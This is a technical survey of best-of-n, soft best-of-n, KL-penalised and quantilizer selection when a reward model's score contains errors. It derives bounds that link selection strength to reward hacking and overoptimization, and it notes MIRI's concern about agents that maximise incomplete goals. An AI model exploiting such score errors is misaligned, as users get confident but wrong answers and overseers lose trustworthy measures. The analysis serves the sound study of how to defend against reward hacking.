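# How hard to select among sampled answers when the reward score is wrong

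## Choosing among sampled answers with an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without training it further. The system draws several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The method is simple and often works very well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it is also common in the later training stages of the leading models. Its main weakness is that the reward model makes mistakes. A larger pool of answers contains more good ones, but also more that the reward model overrates.

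Suppose a student asks a maths question and a language model writes sixteen drafts, which a reward model scores from 0 to 1. Draft 4 is correct and clear. A careful teacher would give it 0.90, and the reward model gives it 0.88. Draft 11 is wrong but confident and neatly laid out. The teacher would give it 0.40, but the reward model gives it 0.93, the highest score of the sixteen. The system therefore returns draft 11, although it would have returned draft 4 if it had stopped after ten drafts.

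The base policy p0 is the distribution the drafts come from, which is the language model's distribution over answers given the prompt. The true reward r is how good an answer really is, and the score s is the number the reward model gives it. The error is D = s − r, so a positive error means the answer is overrated (D is 0.53 for draft 11 and −0.02 for draft 4). Because the drafts are random, D is random too, and statements about "the error" refer to how D varies over answers from p0.

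The true reward, r, depends on the task. Huang and colleagues mention agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of unit tests. In their setting the system can sample answers and look up their scores, but it never observes r. They judge a selection rule by its regret, which is how far its expected true reward falls below that of some better comparison policy. Treating r as a number is an idealisation. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that people who train reward models usually have only pairwise comparisons between answers, and they doubt that a true reward then means anything beyond how it ranks answers.

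### Four ways to select

Best-of-n always picks the answer with the top score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, which also draws n answers but picks one at random, giving an answer with score s a weight of exp(s/T). The operator chooses the temperature T. At T = 0.1, draft 11 is about 1.6 times as likely to be picked as draft 4, since their scores differ by only 0.05. As T falls towards zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and at very high T it amounts to a single random draw from p0.

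Top-fraction selection returns a random answer from the best-scoring 1/M of the base policy's answers. With M = 4 and sixteen drafts, that means roughly a random pick from the best four. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule under the name "quantilizer". The motive, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), was that an agent maximising an incomplete goal may choose extreme solutions nobody intended, while a random pick from the top fraction of ordinary behaviour is less likely to be one. The fraction is defined over the base policy, p0, so drawing more samples locates the cut-off more precisely without making the selection stricter.

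The KL-penalised policy maximises the expected score minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from p0. This divergence is an average of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes each answer than p0 does. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(s/T), where T is now the weight on the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback also targets this policy, and that nobody can sample from it directly because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Soft best-of-n approaches this policy as n grows.

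All of these rules shift probability among answers that p0 can already produce. Selection strength is how far they shift it, which is zero for best-of-n with a single sample. The operator raises it with a larger n, a lower temperature, a smaller fraction or a weaker penalty.

Stronger selection can make the chosen answers worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and used a public reward model to select among up to 512 answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and ended at 1.7%. A fall in true reward under stronger selection is usually called overoptimization, or reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends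 to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Under the conditions that Khalaf and colleagues study, selecting harder on a flawed score can produce this curve, but true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Knowing only that a score has errors therefore helps little in deciding how hard to select on it.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

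Knowing the average size of a reward model's errors is of limited use, as two extreme cases show.

In the first, the score is wrong by the same amount everywhere: s = r + c, an example from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Let c be 0.3 on a scale where true reward runs from 0 to 1. Every single score is badly off, and the mean squared error is 0.09. Yet the score puts the answers in exactly the right order, so best-of-n returns the truly best answer in the pool whatever the size of the pool. The other rules do not suffer either. Adding a constant leaves the top fraction where it was, and in the exponential weights it cancels. Sriraman and Block make a similar point about scale: multiplying a score by a positive constant changes its squared error and does not change which answer best-of-n picks. (It does matter for soft best-of-n, where a score ten times larger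 acts like a temperature ten times lower.)

In the second case the score is right on every answer but one. The base policy produces that answer once in 10,000 draws. Its true reward is 0 and its score is 1, above every other score. The mean squared error is 0.0001, 900 times smaller than in the first case, and the score would correctly rank two randomly drawn answers about 99.98% of the time. But best-of-n returns the worthless answer whenever the pool contains it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That probability is 0.16% for 16 samples, 1% for 100, 63% for 10,000, and nearly 100% for 100,000. Top-fraction selection with M = 100 returns that answer about 1% of the time, however many samples the system draws.

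Real reward models presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and Wahi works out a slightly richer example in full. There are five possible answers, *a* to *e*, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and their scores are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The score is close to the truth on the three common answers and much too generous on the two rare ones. Averaged over the base policy, the score is 0.300 and the true reward 0.309, so a check of the averages would find almost nothing wrong. Wahi's formula for the distribution of the selected answer gives these values:

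| Samples n | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

Selecting by score among eight sampled answers more than doubles the true reward. With a hundred samples, the score is higher still, but the user ends up slightly worse off than with no selection.

Where the score is wrong matters as much as how wrong it is. Wahi also tries a score that is accurate on the rare answers but gives 0.90 to *a*, a worthless and very common answer. With this score, going from one sample to two lowers expected true reward from 0.309 to 0.179. Mild selection doesn't fix this kind of error, because even the weakest selection lowers expected true reward.

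Ranking accuracy seems a natural alternative to error size as a measure of a score's quality, and experiments support it up to a point. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true reward can be computed exactly. A model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program determines which reasons actually decided the case. The researchers damaged the scoring program in various ways, then measured its average error and the chance that it preferred the worse of two explanations. Scorers with similar average errors could differ substantially in how often they chose wrongly. One that could not tell certain related reasons apart had an average error of 0.076 and preferred the worse explanation 4.8% of the time. Another, which did not penalize padding an explanation with irrelevant reasons, had an average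 error of 0.090 but preferred the worse explanation 13.2% of the time.

When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model against a scorer that ignored padding, the model's score rose to 0.974 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Two runs against a scorer that blurred related reasons improved to 0.844 and 0.806. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that errors that preserve the ranking do no harm. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. These were also training runs, which need not behave like best-of-n. Still, the two kinds of flaw clearly had different effects.

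A reward model's ranking accuracy only partly predicts how well best-of-n will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with best-of-n performance, but reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

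Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation of how best-of-n scales on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. A pairwise test measures how often this happens. With many samples, typical answers no longer matter, because best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. An ordinary test set contains few answers with such extreme scores.

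### Light and heavy tails

Much therefore depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. The error D is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(D > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, the error is light-tailed.

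The Gaussian, or bell curve, is light-tailed, while a power law such as P(D > x) = 1/x² (for x of at least 1) is heavy-tailed. With a standard Gaussian error, one draw in a hundred exceeds 2.3, one in ten thousand exceeds 3.7 and one in a million exceeds 4.8. With the power law, the corresponding levels are 10, 100 and 1,000. Taking a hundred times as many samples adds a little over one unit to the largest Gaussian error one should expect in the pool, but multiplies the largest power-law error by ten. If true reward has a light tail, a very high score in the power-law case almost always reflects a very large error. That is the intuition behind Kwa and colleagues' result that extreme selection can keep increasing true reward when the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, but can end up no better than the base policy when the error is heavy-tailed.

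A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so its error has a largest value and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call an error "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. Other papers use these terms differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also recommends hard selection for light tails and caution for heavy ones, but it considers scores between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. This describes the distribution of s, from which we cannot infer how D behaves.

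Light tails alone also don't guarantee that selection will work. In the one-in-ten-thousand example, the error never exceeds 1, so its tail is as light as possible. Selection among enough samples still picks a worthless answer, because the one large error falls on that answer and lifts its score above all the others. The result depends on how the error relates to true reward as well as on the shape of its tail.

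An operator who wants to draw more samples rarely knows the score's error in detail. Often the only evidence is the average error over ordinary answers, which can hide large errors on rare ones. If the mean absolute error under p0 is 0.01, an answer that p0 produces once in ten thousand draws could still have an error of 100 on an unbounded scale. But if the error is the same for every answer, an operator who stops at the top tenth of answers gives up real quality without gaining any safety. The operator therefore needs to know which facts about the error would make harder selection count as safe, and when the evidence justifies mild selection at most.

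## How far a selection rule moves away from the base policy

The three parameters that set selection strength, n, M and T, are not on the same scale. Taking the best of sixteen answers and picking at random from the top sixteenth move the returned answers different distances from the base policy, even though the two rules sound similar.

### Three measures of departure

The usual measures all start from the density ratio

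w(y) = p(y) / p0(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the rule returns answer y. If the base policy writes an answer once in a thousand draws and the rule returns it four times in a thousand, its density ratio is 4. An answer that the rule tends to avoid has a ratio below 1. Three summaries of this ratio matter here:

- KL divergence: the average of log w, in nats (natural logarithms)
- Coverage coefficient C: the average of w
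- Largest density ratio: the maximum of w

Both averages are over the answers the rule returns. (The average of w over the base policy's own answers is always 1.) C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. Without selection, the three measures are 0, 1 and 1.

Because the logarithm is concave, KL ≤ log C ≤ log(max w). A cap on the largest ratio therefore caps C, and a cap on C caps KL, but neither converse holds. The measures differ most on answers that the rule makes much more likely than the base policy does but still rarely returns. Such an answer adds little to KL because the logarithm shrinks its ratio, but it can add a lot to C, and it sets the largest ratio by itself. The next section explains how this difference determines what we can guarantee about reward error from each measure.

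### The cost of best-of-n and of the top fraction

If the score is continuous, so that no two answers tie, we can replace each answer's score with its rank u, the fraction of base-policy draws that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of draws. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the same answer whether it uses scores or ranks.

Under the base policy, u has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with density 1 everywhere. The highest of n independent ranks lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1, this is also the density ratio, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states as a lemma. The three measures follow:

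KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ [log n + (n − 1) log u] du = log n − (n − 1)/n

C = ∫₀¹ (n uⁿ⁻¹)² du = n²/(2n − 1)

max w = n, reached at u = 1.

The second term of the KL formula comes from the average of log u, which is −1/n under the winner's density. For top-fraction selection, the density ratio is M throughout the top 1/M and zero below it, so the three measures are log M, M and M.

| Rule | KL (nats) | C | Largest ratio |
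|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | log n − (n − 1)/n | n²/(2n − 1) | n |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Best of 256 | 4.55 | 128 | 256 |
| Top 1/M | log M | M | M |
| Top 1/4 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |
| Top 1/16 | 2.77 | 16 | 16 |
| Top 1/256 | 5.55 | 256 | 256 |

For large n, best-of-n has a KL divergence about one nat lower than the top-1/n rule and half its coverage coefficient. It stays closer to the base policy because its winner often falls outside the top 1/n, which happens 36% of the time for best-of-16. KL grows slowly with n. In the table, going from 16 samples to 256 multiplies best-of-n's KL by 2.5 and the other two measures by about 16.

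The number of samples limits how far any rule that returns one of n independent draws can move from the base policy, whatever scores the rule uses. The probability that the rule returns an answer y is at most the probability that y appears among the n draws, which is at most n·p0(y). So the largest ratio and C are at most n, and KL is at most log n.

An operator who knows the cut-off score can sample from the top fraction by drawing answers until one clears it, which takes M draws on average. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) analyse this procedure as "rewind-and-repeat" in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They also show how to estimate its KL divergence from the base policy, which is log M, when M is unknown. If the procedure stops at draw k, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1) is an unbiased estimate of log M.

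### When the familiar KL formula is too high

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, although many papers have reported it as the exact value. Answers are discrete, so each one occupies a range of reward ranks as wide as its probability under the base policy. Best-of-n shifts probability towards the top of each range. The formula includes this shift, even though it doesn't affect what the user sees, because all the ranks in a range correspond to the same answer.

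Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) for any n, but the formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256 and keeps growing with n.

The overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two base-policy draws coincide. If that probability is one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula therefore works well for long, free-form text, where two draws rarely coincide. It fails when n is large compared with the number of answers the model is likely to give. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a small Google model, on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" For the prompts with little variety in the answers, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

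They also give a better bound. Write ε for the base probability of the top-scoring answer and q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that the pool misses it. Then

KL ≤ (1 − q) log((1 − q)/ε) + q [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n].

The first term treats the top answer exactly, and the second applies the old calculation to the ranks below it. An operator rarely knows which answer would score highest, so the practical estimate sets ε to the base probability of the answer best-of-n returned and averages over runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average never falls below the true KL divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

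Their proofs assume that every distinct answer has its own score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the bound to tied scores with a shorter proof. Passing two distributions through the same map, even a random one, cannot increase the divergence between them. Turning ranks into answers is such a map, so the divergence computed on ranks is at least as large as the divergence computed on answers. The argument also works for chi-squared and other divergences, and the formulas remain exact when the score is continuous and no two answers share a score.

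Ties are common in practice. For example, a coding task may score a program 1 if it passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose 20% of the base policy's programs pass, nearly all of them are different, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then returns a passing program with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so the density ratio is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/0.2 for every passing program and 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ for every failing one. The table gives each exact value, followed in brackets by the value from the continuous-score formula.

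| n | KL (nats) | C | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 (0.64) | 1.95 (2.29) | 2.95 (4) |
| 16 | 1.44 (1.84) | 4.72 (8.26) | 4.86 (16) |
| 256 | 1.61 (4.55) | 5.00 (128) | 5.00 (256) |

By 256 samples, best-of-n is a random pick from the top fifth, and more samples do not make it more selective. Returning the first passing program drawn is equivalent to a random choice among the passing programs, but returning the shortest one adds a second score, and the divergence from the base policy rises back towards the formula's value. Ties also affect how ε should be set in the better bound. Setting ε to 0.2, the probability of the whole passing group, gives 1.49 nats at n = 16, close to the true 1.44, while setting it to the tiny probability of one particular program brings the bound back to roughly 1.84.

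### Soft best-of-n and the exponentially tilted policy

Best-of-n is not in general the most economical way to buy score with KL divergence. The KL-penalised policy is, and a short calculation shows why. Write this exponentially tilted policy as

p_T(y) = p0(y) exp(s(y)/T) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(s/T) over the base policy. For any policy p, the expected score minus the penalty works out as

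E_p[s] − T·KL(p‖p0) = T log Z − T·KL(p‖p_T).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p = p_T. So the tilted policy is the unique solution, and no other policy with the same KL divergence from p0 has a higher expected score.

The tilted policy's density ratio is exp(s/T)/Z, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The policy is the same as best-of-n, whose ratio is n uⁿ⁻¹, only when s is a constant plus T(n − 1) log u. The tilted policy's coverage coefficient is the average of exp(2s/T) divided by the square of the average of exp(s/T), with both averages taken over the base policy. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), this coefficient rises as T falls, approaching 1 divided by the base policy's total probability of the top-scoring answers.

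Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted policy using n draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining gap. If p_(n,T) is the distribution of answers that soft best-of-n returns and C is the tilted policy's coverage coefficient, then

KL(p_T‖p_(n,T)) ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/n).

The number of samples must therefore be much larger than C. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n for any base policy. Under this worst-case bound, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 nats takes 14 samples at T = 0.5, 366 at T = 0.2 and about 55,000 at T = 0.1. In a three-answer example from the same paper, ordinary best-of-n fell visibly short of the best trade-off between score and KL until n reached about 50, while soft best-of-n could stay close to it throughout.

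The paper's further claim that a gap of order 1/n is the best possible seems to be wrong. Its proof uses a case with two answers, where the probability of each answer is off by an amount of order 1/n. KL divergence grows with the square of small deviations, so the gap in that case shrinks like 1/n². With two equally likely answers, one weighted three times as heavily as the other, the bound at n = 100 is 0.0025 nats and the true gap is about 0.00001. The bound remains valid, but it can be far above the true gap for large pools.

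For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues bound the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base policy p0 by log[n/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−1/T))], which is 1.66 nats for n = 16 and T = 0.5. This bound doesn't depend on how common high-scoring answers are. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove that soft best-of-n has no larger a KL divergence from the base policy than the tilted policy it approximates, for every n and even when the scores are unbounded.

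They also give an estimate that an operator can compute from the scores alone. For a pool of n answers with selection probabilities λ₁ to λₙ, the operator computes the sum of λᵢ log(nλᵢ). This sum is zero when all the answers are equally likely to be selected and log n when one is certain to be. Its average over many pools is an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from p0, and it exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by less than log 2. In Phan and colleagues' simulations, averaging over 16 pools was enough for a reliable upper bound.

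### Whole answers and single symbols

A system can also select while it is generating an answer, by drawing several candidates for the next symbol (or the next block of text), keeping a good one and continuing. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares this with selecting among complete answers in a toy model, where an answer consists of m independent symbols and its score is the average of theirs. In this model, tilting whole answers at temperature T gives the same policy as tilting each symbol at temperature mT, but the two approaches need very different numbers of samples to reach that policy.

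Suppose an answer has 100 symbols, each good with probability one half. Drawing two candidates for each symbol and keeping the better one gives 75 good symbols on average and takes 200 symbol draws. Only about one in 3.5 million complete answers has at least 75 good symbols. Long answers all have nearly the same average quality, just as long runs of coin flips all have nearly the same share of heads, so selecting among complete answers gains little. In general, raising the average quality of an answer with m symbols by ε takes at least about exp(2mε²) complete answers, which is exponential in the length.

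Symbol-by-symbol selection needs fewer samples, but that does not keep it closer to the base policy. Its KL divergence from the base policy here is 0.131 nats per symbol, or 13.1 nats for the answer. Beirami and colleagues bound the divergence of such rules by the expected number of blocks times the usual formula, which gives 19.3 nats. A rule that picks from n complete answers has a divergence of at most log n, so it needs at least e^13.1, or 480,000, draws to move as far. Phan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that similarly puts the number of samples needed to imitate a target policy by reweighting at roughly exp(KL).

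The convergence bound for soft best-of-n also implies that n must grow exponentially with the answer's length, because the coverage coefficients of independent symbols multiply. If each of m symbols contributes C₁, the whole answer has C = C₁ᵐ, and n must be large compared with that. (The paper prints (C₁ − 1)ᵐ where the algebra gives C₁ᵐ − 1, but its conclusion about exponential growth still holds.) Real text is not a string of independent symbols, however, and selecting at every step requires calling a reward model each time, one that can judge unfinished answers.

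### Equal KL, unequal departure

Best-of-256 has the same KL divergence as a random pick from the top 1/94 of answers, but its largest density ratio is 256 rather than 94. Other pairs of rules with equal KL divergence differ far more. The symbol-by-symbol rule above has a KL divergence of 13.1 nats, a coverage coefficient of about 5 billion and a largest density ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁷, which belongs to the answer with all 100 symbols good. For a top-fraction rule with the same KL divergence, the coverage coefficient and the largest density ratio are both 480,000.

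The gap can also appear at small KL. Suppose one answer has base probability one in a million and a score of 1, while all others score 0. At T = 0.092, the tilted policy returns that answer about 5% of the time. Its KL divergence is only 0.49 nats, less than that of best-of-4, but its coverage coefficient is about 2,500, against 2.3 for best-of-4, and its largest density ratio is about 50,000, against 4. Soft best-of-16 at the same temperature returns that answer at most 16 times in a million, because its pool of samples rarely contains it. The tilted policy, which is the target of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, is not limited by a pool.

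## Matching the limit on selection to what is known about the error

The density ratio w links the score's error on ordinary answers, which an operator can check, to its error on the selected answers that users receive. Averaging over the selected policy p is the same as averaging over p0 with w as a weight:

E_p[D] = E_p0[w D].

The largest possible result depends on what the operator knows about D and which summary of w the selection rule keeps small.

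### Three inequalities

Suppose the operator knows only the average absolute error, e = E_p0|D|. If the density ratio never exceeds M, replacing w by M can only increase the average:

E_p|D| = E_p0[w|D|] ≤ M e.

An operator who knows the root mean square error, e = √(E_p0[D²]), can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The average of w² over p0 equals the average of w over p, which is the coverage coefficient C. Therefore

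E_p|D| ≤ √(E_p0[w²]) · √(E_p0[D²]) = e√C.

A limit on KL divergence is enough if the error has exponential moments, meaning that E_p0[exp(λD)] is finite for some λ > 0. The identity that gave the tilted policy in the previous section also holds with D in place of s and 1/λ in place of T. Its last term is never positive, so leaving it out gives

E_p[D] ≤ [KL(p‖p0) + log E_p0[exp(λD)]] / λ.

The most useful case is sub-Gaussian error, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Write μ for the average error under p0. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale a if log E_p0[exp(λ(D − μ))] ≤ λ²a²/2 for every λ. (For a Gaussian, the scale is the standard deviation.) The bound then becomes μ + KL/λ + λa²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/a:

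E_p[D] ≤ μ + a√(2KL).

Best-of-16 has a largest density ratio of 16, a coverage coefficient of 8.26 and a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, which gives these bounds:

| Known about the error under p0 | Bound on the selected error |
|---|---|
| Average absolute error 0.01 | 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 |
| Root mean square error 0.02 | √8.26 × 0.02 ≈ 0.057 |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale 0.02 and average zero | √3.67 × 0.02 ≈ 0.038 |

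Errors that nearly reach these bounds are easy to construct. If the error is 10 on the best-scoring thousandth of answers and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01, and best-of-16 selection raises that average to 0.159. The root-mean-square bound is exact when the error is proportional to the density ratio. For the sub-Gaussian bound, if all answers are equally good and their scores differ only through Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.02, the highest-scoring of sixteen answers has an average error of 0.035.

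Going from 16 samples to 256 multiplies the first bound by 16, the second by 3.9 and the third by 1.6. An operator who can tolerate a selected error of 0.1 could therefore draw 10 samples if they know only the average absolute error in the table, 49 if they know the root mean square error, and about 730,000 if they know the sub-Gaussian scale. The last figure is doubtful because it depends on how the error behaves in events that happen about once in a million draws, and no ordinary test set is large enough to measure that.

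### Weaker knowledge needs a stricter limit

A cap on the coverage coefficient C is not enough if the operator knows only the average absolute error. Suppose one answer has base probability one in a million and an error of 10,000, while every other answer has an error of zero. The average error under the base policy is 0.01. A rule that returns this answer once in a thousand draws, and otherwise follows the base policy, has a coverage coefficient of only about 2, but its average error is 10. A cap on the largest density ratio would exclude this rule if set below 1,000, the ratio for that answer. A cap on KL divergence is even more permissive than a cap on C, and it gives no comparable guarantee when the error lacks exponential moments.

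Two further cases complete the list:

| Known about the error under p0 | What the operator must limit | Bound on the selected error |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average only | Everything: p must equal p0 | The same average |
| Average absolute error e | Largest density ratio M | M e |
| Root mean square error e | Coverage coefficient C | e√C |
| Sub-Gaussian scale a, average μ | KL divergence | μ + a√(2KL) |
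| Never more than b | Nothing | b |

A signed average of the error under p0 puts almost no limit on the average error after selection, because large errors can cancel. Any policy other than p0 makes some answers more likely and others less likely. If the error is hugely positive on the answers that become more likely and hugely negative on the others, it can average zero under p0 and still have an arbitrarily large average after selection. By contrast, an error that never exceeds b cannot average more than b under any rule, but this helps only if b is small. If scores and rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed 1 anyway, so knowing that b = 1 adds no information.

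More detailed knowledge of the error does not always give a lower bound. The two extreme cases from the start were a constant error of 0.3 and an error of 1 on a single answer that the base policy writes once in 10,000 draws. For best-of-16, the three inequalities bound the constant error by 4.8, 0.86 and 0.3. The last is exact because a constant has a sub-Gaussian scale of zero. For the rare error, the order reverses to 0.0016, 0.029 and 0.45, and the first and simplest inequality is almost exact. The rare error has a root mean square of 0.01, but its smallest valid sub-Gaussian scale is 0.23 because the scale has to cover one event far outside the usual range. An operator who has all three figures can use the lowest bound.

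### A ceiling on the gain

The sub-Gaussian inequality holds for any quantity with suitable tails, including reward. Mroueh uses it to limit how much reward any method can gain for a given KL divergence. If the reward under the base policy is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then for every policy p

E_p[r] − E_p0[r] ≤ σ√(2KL(p‖p0)).

For best-of-n, the formula from the previous section gives the KL divergence. With σ = 0.2, sixteen samples can raise the average reward by at most 0.38 and 256 samples by at most 0.60. Doubling the limit takes four times the KL divergence, so doubling it from its value at sixteen samples takes about 4,200 samples. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found in experiments that the reward a system optimises grows roughly with √KL, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. The inequality explains why a better algorithm could not have made the reward grow faster.

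This ceiling depends on the tails of the reward distribution. Mroueh also treats sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential. For these, the ceiling rises to σ√(2KL) + c·KL, where c is a second parameter of the distribution. A base policy that occasionally writes outstanding answers therefore leaves more room for selection than one whose answers are all of similar quality. A bounded reward is always sub-Gaussian, but Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a layer with unbounded output, so for them the tail condition has to be assumed.

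The ceiling on the score limits apparent improvement, part of which may be error. Mroueh derives a lower ceiling for true reward by assuming that the score's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence of the policy tilted towards true reward. Mroueh obtains the new ceiling by subtracting a term proportional to that divergence, and takes this to explain why true reward eventually falls in experiments. The explanation rests mostly on the assumption, which already states that the score becomes more inflated further from the base policy.

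If the error is sub-Gaussian, its bound and the ceiling on the score's gain both grow with √KL. When the scores are Gaussian, best-of-n achieves over 90% of that ceiling for pools of 4, 16 or 256. The guaranteed true reward therefore keeps rising as the pool grows from 4 to 256, if the error scale is well below the spread of the scores. But if an operator knows only the average absolute error e, the bound is M e, which grows in proportion to M and eventually exceeds any gain in a bounded score.

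### The quantilizer theorems

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) deals with this case, in which the operator knows only an average. Taylor considers a cost c(y) ≥ 0, the harm an answer does that the score leaves out. This could be overrating, with c = max(D, 0), or damage to a third party that nobody thought to score.

The theorems assume that the cost is never negative. The bound is useful only if M times the average cost under the base policy is tolerable. Taylor assumes nothing about which answers are costly, how bad the worst one is or how cost relates to score.

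The cost bound is that top-1/M selection satisfies

E_p[c] ≤ M · E_p0[c].

The proof again uses the average-error inequality, because the density ratio is at most M and the cost is never negative. In MIRI's example, choosing at random from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and the bound is a hundred times for the top 1%. When c is 1 for some unwanted event and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of that event. If the base policy causes the event once in a million draws, selecting from the top 1% causes it at most once in 10,000.

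MIRI applies this to the standard worry that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to do the job. If the base policy almost never delegates to a maximiser, a quantilizer with moderate M rarely will either.

By Taylor's optimality theorem, top-1/M selection has the highest expected score of all policies that satisfy the cost bound for every non-negative cost function.

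To prove it, take a cost that is 1 on a single answer y and 0 on all others. The cost bound then reads p(y) ≤ M p0(y). Since this holds for each answer in turn, no eligible policy has a density ratio above M anywhere. Now let p* be the top-1/M policy and t its cut-off score. Because both policies sum to one,

E_p*[s] − E_p[s] = Σ [p*(y) − p(y)] · [s(y) − t].

Above the cut-off, p* equals M p0, which is at least p, so both brackets are non-negative. Below it, p* is zero, so neither bracket is positive. Terms for answers exactly at the cut-off are zero. Every term is therefore at least zero, so p* scores at least as well as p.

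One commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Staying close to a trusted policy is a familiar idea, and the usual KL penalty already does it. The theorem shows what to do when an operator trusts the base policy but can specify nothing about the cost except its sign. (A later derivation reaches top-fraction selection from a quite different starting point, the win rate.)

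Best-of-n satisfies the same bound with M = n, since its density ratio never exceeds n, but its answers score somewhat lower. The best of 16 draws outranks 94.1% of base-policy answers on average, while a random answer from the top sixteenth outranks 96.9%. Combining the two rules closes most of the gap. If the system draws n answers and returns one of the best k at random, it returns each draw with probability at most 1/k, so the density ratio is at most n/k. Picking at random from the best 4 of 64 therefore satisfies the bound for M = 16 exactly, and the chosen answer outranks 96.2% of base-policy answers on average.

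The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. This seems too pessimistic for language models, where the procedure only requires sampling answers, sorting them by score and picking one at random from the top fraction. The difficult part is finding a base policy whose average harm is low enough to remain acceptable after selection multiplies it.

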